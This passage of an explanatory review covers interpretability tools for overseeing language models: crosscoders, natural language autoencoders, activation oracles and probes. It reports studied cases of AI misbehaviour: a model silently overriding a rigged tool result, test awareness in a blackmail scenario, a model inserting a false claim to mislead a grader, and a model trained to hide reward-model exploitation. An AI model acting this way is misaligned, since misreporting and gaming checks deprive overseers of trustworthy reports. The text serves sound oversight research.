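| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 features failed the latent scaling test, while most of the 134 BatchTopK features passed. The original crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in almost the same direction. But fine-tuning probably added more than 134 features. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest length ratios, more passed the test than among the original 3,176.

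An intervention supported the correction. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own. They used the second through tenth tokens of each response, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest length ratios closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. With the original crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive closed less of the gap than those that looked less exclusive.

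The features that remain are often easy to understand. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences. "When were you scared?" activates the second over three times as strongly as "When are people scared?". Several concern refusals, including one that is active on a hostile remark about French people but not on a request for bomb-making instructions.

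Even so, the crosscoder misses a good deal. Over whole responses, using all its features closed 59% of the gap between the models, while transferring only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. That part could easily contain a change that matters for long answers.

Later versions address other weaknesses. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a fixed share of the features for each model, so that training can't turn them into shared ones. On artificial data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature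 that controlled whether the model censored its answers on topics sensitive in China. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are still not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that fine-tuning on a narrow task produces.

### Showing the inputs that two models group differently

Crosscoders explain a difference through features, which someone still has to interpret. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, skip the features and show a person groups of inputs that are close together in one model but not in the other. Their method, RDX, needs no training. For each input i, it ranks all the other inputs by their distance from i, once in model A and once in model B. If D_A and D_B are the ranks of input j, the difference is

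G = tanh(γ (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B))

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. A negative value means that the two inputs are closer in A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. If j is the nearest input to i in A and the 101st nearest in B, the fraction is −100. If its ranks are 500 and 600, the fraction is only −0.2, although both ranks differ by 100. RDX then looks for groups whose members are all closer to each other in A than in B, and displays 9 to 25 examples from each.

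Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on differences they had created. They trained two image networks on handwritten digits, some of them flipped upside down. One network was trained to give a flipped digit its usual label, and the other to give it a new one. RDX produced groups in which the first network mixed normal and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s, as expected from its training. Two standard methods that analyse each network separately produced groups with no clear connection to this difference.

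RDX also did better on a numerical measure, which counts how often two inputs in a displayed group are closer in A than in B. This measure favours RDX, which searches for exactly such pairs, so the differences it recovered are better evidence. Because RDX uses ranks, a constant shift or a change of scale does not affect it, but a direction with very high variance can still determine which inputs count as neighbours. The researchers tested only image models, with up to about 5,000 inputs. In a comparison of maple species, only some of the groups matched differences in how the models classified the images.

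For a language model, the displayed groups would contain texts. An overseer might find that a fine-tuned model places requests for medical advice next to requests for illegal drugs, while the original model keeps them apart. The overseer could check this more easily than a feature label or a verbal description of the difference, by reading the texts and seeing how each model answers them.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

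Programmers review a new version of a program by looking at the lines that changed, and Lindsey and colleagues hope safety reviewers can do the same with models. The main advantage is that reviewers don't need to know in advance what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing versions this way might have caught the excessive flattery that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o introduced in April 2025, though nobody tested this. They also report that Anthropic used such a comparison to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware during training that it was being evaluated.

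Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it for passing tests. A crosscoder comparing the agent before and after this training finds a feature that is active when the agent deletes a test and seems to exist only in the new version. The developer can use latent scaling to check whether the old version really lacked the feature. If it did, the developer can switch the feature off in the new version and see whether the agent stops deleting tests. If the agent stops, that would be good evidence that training changed something that matters for this behaviour.

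It still wouldn't show that the agent had learned a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that the model now uses in new situations. This may not matter much to an overseer, since a familiar concept used in the wrong situation can do just as much harm.

Finding no suspicious feature is much weaker evidence. The change may be too subtle, or it may lie in the part of the activations the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct. It may also appear only in situations missing from the comparison texts, such as when the agent can edit a test suite. And if the original model already tended to delete tests, the crosscoder would correctly list the feature as shared, and a reviewer who looked only at the changes would miss it.

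## Translating activations into sentences and checking them

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English sentences, so a reviewer doesn't have to interpret a list of features first. The reviewer still has to check whether the sentences are true. Claims about the text the model was reading are easy to check against that text, but checking claims about what the model was planning requires another representation of the same computation.

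### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model being studied. The *verbalizer* is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt to write a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It predicts the activation from the passages, without access to the activation itself or the original text.

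Training tries to make the guess as close as possible to the original:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Let h be the activation, z the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and AR(z) the reconstructor's estimate of h from z. The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction counts. If the estimate also has a length of 1, the squared distance between h and AR(z) is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This distance is about 0.27 at 30 degrees and 1 at 60 degrees.

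Two unmodified copies of the model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

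Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries under instructions to list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text breaks off. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe a model's thinking from summaries based only on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, training switches to reinforcement learning and no longer needs the summaries. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from each. If the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the description with the error of 0.2 more likely and the one with 0.6 less likely. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it had after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three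 Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, and paraphrasing or translating their descriptions lowered it only slightly.

The descriptions also became more informative, though some of the gains were small. On one set of classification questions about the original text, a reader who saw only the description of a Claude Opus 4.6 activation answered 83% correctly after the warm start and 86% at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind, so the scores measure an NLA's progress rather than the need for one.

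NLAs also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to look at.

### Asking an activation a question

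The verbalizer determines what its description covers, so a researcher with a specific question, such as whether the model takes the user for a child, may prefer an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some came from conversations in which the assistant had been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's tone. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from, a task that requires no labels.

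The oracle reads a question with a placeholder token in it. At the placeholder, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations of very different sizes have the same influence.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. These results are impressive because the oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, it did worse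 than a method that uses only the model's text.

Oracles have a weakness in that the question itself gives them something to build a plausible answer around. In oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. Asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can easily guess "yes", whereas an NLA that brings up Russian unprompted had no such hint. These oracles were trained with a simple recipe and a single set of questions, so better ones may be less fragile. Still, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes vague and invented answers as a continuing problem, citing a 2026 workshop paper by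 Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

### Whether the sentences come from the model or from the reader

Suppose an oracle receives an activation from the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The model under study may have represented Paris, or the oracle may have recovered the words "Eiffel Tower" from the activation and supplied the city from its own training. In the second case, the overseer could have learned as much by reading the prompt.

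Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about facts such as a country's currency. They compared two methods of reading activations against a baseline in which the same language model answered from the prompt text alone. One was the supervised method that activation oracles extend, and the other was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64% of questions correctly, the supervised method 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With a model from Mistral, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%.

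Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original prompt from activations. Another model that read only the reconstructed prompt did about as well as the supervised method on most of the questions, so the activations contained enough of the prompt to answer them that way. In a further experiment, they gave the reader knowledge that the model under study lacked. The reader often answered from this knowledge, wrongly attributing it to the other model.

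These results are a serious problem for the benchmarks, but activation readers can still find something new, as they did in the secret-word tests. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle came from the original model, which had never learned it, so neither recovering the prompt nor general knowledge explains the successes. Li and colleagues also didn't test NLAs, whose descriptions sometimes quote the prompt but are too short to reproduce a long one in full.

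*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also says that recovered text makes oracles hard to evaluate. It suggests improving the training conversations, using activations from several layers and positions at once, and injecting the activation more strongly. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels, but nobody has found one yet.

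### English prompts with Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such conversation. Its descriptions kept mentioning Russian, and some suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt doesn't seem to explain this, because the mentions of Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

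They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions named the right language long before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever named another foreign language. An NLA that mentioned languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

The early and persistent mentions led the researchers to suspect the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian, the model would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples.

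The search was a good test because the training data do not depend on the NLA, and the researchers could have found nothing. Finding the bad examples supports the idea that they caused the switching, though retraining the model without them would be a stronger test. It gives less support to the NLA's claim that the model thought the user was Russian. The model might have represented only that a Russian answer was likely, and nothing about the user's first language. The faulty data would explain that too.

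### The tool that returned 492

In another case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. An overseer who saw only the correct answer would have no reason to object.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how strongly SAE features contribute to a particular output and to one another. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the earlier one contributed more.

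The graph confirmed a specific claim using a different method. The two methods aren't fully independent, since both read activations from the same run, but false details in an NLA's output would have no obvious way of getting into the graph. The graph is still an estimate. A stronger test would be to switch off the "ends with 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492.

The NLA's descriptions also included references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The graph provides no evidence about deception. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That seems the more cautious reading, but it relies entirely on the NLA and assumes that a plan would have shown up in the earlier descriptions.

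### Detecting test awareness that a model doesn't mention

Developers test models in staged situations before release. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, and it may not write down its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude could use the affair to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. An NLA description from the same run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

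Because nobody can look up what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower its belief that it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they chose 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and used an automatic grader to assess the description of each. They flagged the transcript if at least one description referred to a test. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions that two of them graded by hand.

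| What the researchers changed | Where they tried it | Effect on flagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | 16 evaluations and several samples of real use | More than 5% flagged on 10 of the evaluations, and 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test" in the activations | 6 evaluations | More flagged after adding it and fewer after subtracting it, on all 6 |
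| Rewriting prompts to resemble real requests | 11 evaluations | Fewer or equally many on all 11, with several differences small enough to be chance |

On 7 of the 10 evaluations where the NLA flagged more than 5% of cases, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, reports that the NLA flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding and 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, but less than 1% of claude.ai conversations.

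Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA's output reflected the topic rather than a suspicion. The 4% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. A 6% flag rate on an evaluation is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary use, whereas 26% is well above this range.

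The absolute rates depend on the rule that a transcript is flagged if at least one of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged even with nothing to find, and using 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise this to about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not as the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

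The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling only 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An overseer who relied on the NLA alone would have missed suspicion that the model had stated openly.

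### Whether training makes the descriptions less accurate

Many of an NLA's specific claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. They compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful but limited evidence, because the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions and could repeat a mistake.

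In their measurements, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, disagree. They retrained NLAs by the same recipe on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model split every description into separate claims and checked each against the original text. The *assertion risk* R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. A separate check counted writing defects D, such as unfinished sentences. Lek and colleagues combined the two into an index relative to the values after the warm start:

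I = ½ (R / R_start + D / D_start)

The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. But the index makes the disagreement with Anthropic look larger than it is, because half of the index measures writing quality, which Anthropic also found to decline. If the assertion risk rises from 70% to 80% and the defects go from 0.7 to 1.5 per description, the index rises from 1 to 1.64, with the defects adding 0.57 and the false claims 0.07. The actual changes were about this size. The risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, while the number of defects roughly doubled or more.

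The findings still disagree, since a rise of up to 11 points isn't flat. The difference could come from the models, the summaries used for the warm start, or the judges, which were different language models with different instructions. Lek and colleagues also cite a July 2026 report by Zhang and Turner in which claims became less plausible during training. Both sides may be right about the NLAs they trained.

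For each of the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims lacked support in the text. Some of these claims may still be true, because a claim counts as unsupported if the text doesn't settle it. The judge also left out predictions of future text and claims about the model's hidden processing, so the figures don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about a model's plans.

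A false claim can still help the reconstructor, as with the Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. In another text that Lek and colleagues used, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they indicate that the text contains someone's real name, and two of them resemble "Grizzell", so training can reward them.

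Lek and colleagues tested how much such descriptions help a judge answer questions about a text. They wrote questions whose answers differ between two similar texts, such as who lent the book when Alice lends it to Bob in one text and Bob lends it to Alice in the other. The right description multiplied the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer by about 1.2 to 1.3 after the warm start, and by 1.4 to 1.6 later in training. The description of the other text divided that probability by 1.6 to 2.3 at first and by 2.5 to 6.4 later. Training made the descriptions more specific, which increased both the benefit of having the right description and the harm of having the wrong one.

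### A training signal that rewards partial information

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to having to guess a single activation. If an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, then without a description, a guess of "right" has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. With a true description of the activation as horizontal, the same guess has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. The reward is therefore unchanged, even though the description rules out half of the possibilities.

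Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), pointing right, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to "up" as to "right". The description "horizontal" rules out "up", and the noisy copy is far from "left", so the reconstructor can identify "right" and the description earns a reward.

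The table shows the assertion risk for each version. Anthropic did not release an NLA for Apertus.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained with the original recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept the risk near or below its level after the warm start, and its descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as those from the original recipe. However, most of its claims about the text were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues point out that their reward favours descriptions that help predict the activation, whether or not they are true. The two methods also differed in some technical details besides the reward, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

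### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Accurate reconstruction may be the wrong test of a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from characterizing it. In the paper's example, a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list *identifies* the activation by helping the reconstructor locate it, and the claim *characterizes* the activation by stating what it does. If the list is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstructor would do just as well with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

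This argument is sound for the reconstruction score, which measures the distance between two vectors, so a false sentence that leads to the right vector gets a perfect score. Anthropic's finding that false claims help reconstruction more when they are close to the topic fits this well. But Šekrst and Geld describe an idealized case. In practice, a false characterization would probably shift the reconstruction somewhat, and they don't measure by how much. The claims Anthropic deleted were all about the text, so no experiment has yet compared true and false characterizations.

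Steering experiments provide a better test because they look at what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the line break indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, subtracted the first from the second, and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

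h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the difference and α sets the strength. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead.

The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be only partly preserved in the reconstruction. Replacing the entire activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan, which supports the first explanation.

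The result shows that the direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" can change the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan. Adding a vector related to mice might make "mouse" more likely in almost any sentence, and adding a large enough vector in any direction might make "rabbit" less likely. The researchers acknowledge the first possibility. Adding the same vector at a token that shouldn't matter for the rhyme would help rule it out.

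Their other steering experiment avoids this weakness. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a short formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of a token at the end of the formula and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after steering with a random vector. The edit didn't add the word "odd" or any particular number, so it can't have worked by promoting the words in the answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour didn't seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

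Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but leave open whether the state is a belief, a copy of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output. Their caution is reasonable, because "even numbers are rewarded" is a claim about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. Neither steering experiment tested a claim about a hidden motive.

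The same objection applies to test awareness. Šekrst and Geld argue that the three manipulations show only that some state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to them in much the same way as a belief in being tested. Researchers could separate the two by using artificial-looking prompts from real users and natural-looking prompts in which the model learns from a stray file name that it is in a test. If the NLA's output mentions tests only for the second group, the artificial look of the prompts can't explain it.

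Anthropic's announcement of NLAs describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts into text", but also cautions that the descriptions can be wrong and that the company tries to confirm them by independent methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld reply that such methods are least available where an overseer needs them most, because a model that is really concealing a goal doesn't come with a record of that goal.

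To reduce the work of checking, they propose applying the editing method from the rhyme experiment to individual claims. An overseer changes one characterizing claim and rebuilds the activation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, its score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the overseer steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They also propose listing identifying and characterizing claims separately, and labelling the characterizing claims as hypotheses until they pass this test.

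A test of Claude Mythos Preview shows how this might work. The task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. According to the NLA, the model regarded this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. An overseer could change "mislead the grader" to "inform the grader" in the description and use the edited version to steer the model. If the model then left out the false line or admitted to the macro, that would be some evidence for the claim about its motive. If nothing changed, the overseer would have learned little, because the method failed about half the time even with a rhyme that the researchers already expected.

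### Describing the difference between two models

A reviewer can also give an NLA the difference between two activations. If a fine-tuned model and its original are given the same prompt, subtracting one activation from the other leaves what fine-tuning changed, which the NLA can describe. But an NLA is trained on whole activations, so it isn't obvious that its description of a difference means anything.

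Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with word analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and checked whether the NLA's description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations and four open models, the description contained the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The combination still produced the right word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the activation for the third word ("woman" in this example) never did so alone, which suggests the NLA wasn't just naming a word associated with it.

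They then used versions of the secret-word models made from each of the four. With prompts unrelated to the game, the descriptions of the differences contained the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. Tokens before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt, worked best. Activations there don't depend on what the user writes, so a reviewer may be able to find the word without designing a good question and before the model has answered anything.

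These descriptions need a control because the researchers rescale every difference to a fixed length, so an NLA can describe a tiny, meaningless difference as fluently as a large one. The words "book" and "song" appeared in the descriptions for nearly all the fine-tuned models, so their appearance for the models hiding those two words is not convincing evidence that the NLA detected them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a description with those for other fine-tuned models. They also found that an NLA made for the original model usually works on lightly fine-tuned versions, but not on one that had been further trained extensively on code.

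Additional training on differences helped more with Qwen2.5-7B than with Gemma-3-12B. For secret words that the NLA had not seen in this training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% with Gemma-3-12B.

A secret word is an easy target because a program can search for it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. An automatic auditor read each method's output and tried to infer what the fine-tuning had taught, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering. An auditor that could only send five prompts to the two models scored 1.80.

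The NLA's descriptions often contained the answer, but they tended to open with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article tone", and to mention financial advice only in passing. The auditor took the repeated remarks about style to be the main finding. Repetition had helped Anthropic's researchers pick out true claims about a text, but here it reflected the verbalizer's tendency to describe style.

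## Using several views together in audits and monitoring

A second view is worth having if it helps an overseer catch or explain misbehaviour that the first would have missed. Taylor and colleagues note that language models now commonly monitor an agent by reading the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. It is an open question whether activations would add much to this, and the evidence comes from benchmarks, audits of deliberately flawed models and one large real incident.

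### The same reasoning as text and as activations

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared eight ways of reading a model's reasoning on nine tasks, most of them with the open model Qwen3-32B. Four were versions of a monitor built on GPT-5.2, which read the text and a description of the task, with or without a few labelled examples, and gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100. Another method, TF-IDF, only counted the words in the text, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

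The remaining three were probes on the activations. The linear probe used the activation at the last token. The attention probe used the whole sequence and learned which tokens mattered. The SAE probe used each feature's peak activation. The probes and the word-count method learned from a few hundred to about 46,000 labelled examples, depending on the task.

On the seven tasks with yes-or-no answers, a method's score was the share of positive cases it got right multiplied by the share of negative cases it got right. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always saying yes scores 1 × 0 = 0. Ivanova and colleagues cared most about results on a new kind of data, because a method can do well on familiar data by learning accidental patterns.

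| What the method had to predict | Result on a new kind of data |
|---|---|
| Whether Qwen would stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Probes and word counts far ahead, GPT-5.2 below chance |
| Whether a frustrated Gemma 3 27B would type a command to delete itself | Linear and SAE probes ahead |
| Whether the reasoning would raise or lower the confidence Qwen reported later | No method clearly above chance, GPT-5.2 declined least |
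| Whether Qwen agreed with a user only because the user had stated a preference | Most methods near chance, word counts declined least |
| Whether Qwen followed a professor's hint | Attention probe ahead |
| Whether Qwen seldom gives this answer | Most methods barely above chance |
| Whether the reasoning was unusually long for the question | GPT-5.2 and the attention probe ahead |

The largest gap was in predicting when Qwen would stop reasoning. To label the test cases, the researchers continued each piece of partial reasoning 50 times and kept only those where at least 45 continuations agreed. Every probe ranked a piece that was about to end above one that wasn't more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 answered yes in at least 93% of cases, although yes was correct in only half.

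Like the probes, the word-count method did far better than GPT-5.2, and it used only the text. The text therefore contained the signal, but GPT-5.2 couldn't use it without thousands of examples. The probes' advantage on this task may come mostly from their training rather than from information found only in the activations.

The task with a professor's hint resembles Anthropic's experiment with planted hints, except that its hint always pointed to the correct answer. In earlier versions the hint could point to a wrong answer, and the monitors did extremely well just by checking whether Qwen's answer was right. On familiar data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the attention probe scored 0.60. On everyday physical problems, the attention probe scored 0.67, while GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46 and word counts fell from 0.65 to 0.40. An overseer who chose a method by its results on familiar data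 would have chosen the wrong one for the new data, though the new data contained only 20 questions.

Many of the failures on new data came from badly placed thresholds. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.7 to 0.9 to flattering answers about moral dilemmas and 0.2 to 0.4 to sincere ones, so the overseer sets the alarm at 0.5. On questions about sarcasm, flattering answers score 0.3 to 0.45 and sincere ones 0.1 to 0.2. The probe still ranks every flattering answer above every sincere one, but it never raises an alarm. A few labelled answers about sarcasm would be enough to move the threshold.

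A method that performs well may also be detecting the wrong thing. On the flattery task, a simple measure of how undecided Qwen was during its reasoning separated flattering from sincere answers well, even on new data, so a probe that seems to detect flattery could be detecting indecision instead.

Ivanova and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which language-model monitors do badly, and tried only one monitor model with a few prompts. They don't claim probes are better for monitoring in general. They also scored each method separately, so the results don't show how much a probe would add for an overseer who already has a monitor reading the text.

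### Audits of a model with a planted flaw

Researchers need a model whose flaw they already know to find out whether a tool helps auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a flaw that Marks and colleagues designed for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The flaw concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Haiku first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

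The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and in some tests it could also search the training data or read activations with an NLA or an SAE. To succeed, it had to show that the model knew these biases were documented errors of reward models, not just report that the model puts chocolate in everything.

| Training data the auditor could search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
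|---|---|---|
| None | Auditor sometimes found the cause | No reliable benefit |
| Only the early data, including the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable benefit |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable benefit |

In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, ran the NLA on the answer and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The NLA helped the auditor connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but it didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

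Auditors that could search only the early data did better than those that could search everything. Auditors tended to assume that a flaw comes from later training, so they searched the later data when they had it. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as nearly a distraction in that case.

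The success without training data is the most important result, because outside auditors may not have such data and earlier audits of this model had depended on it. However, the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned the content of the invented documents. Some of its descriptions may come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. One could test this by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku and checking whether its descriptions still mention reward-model biases.

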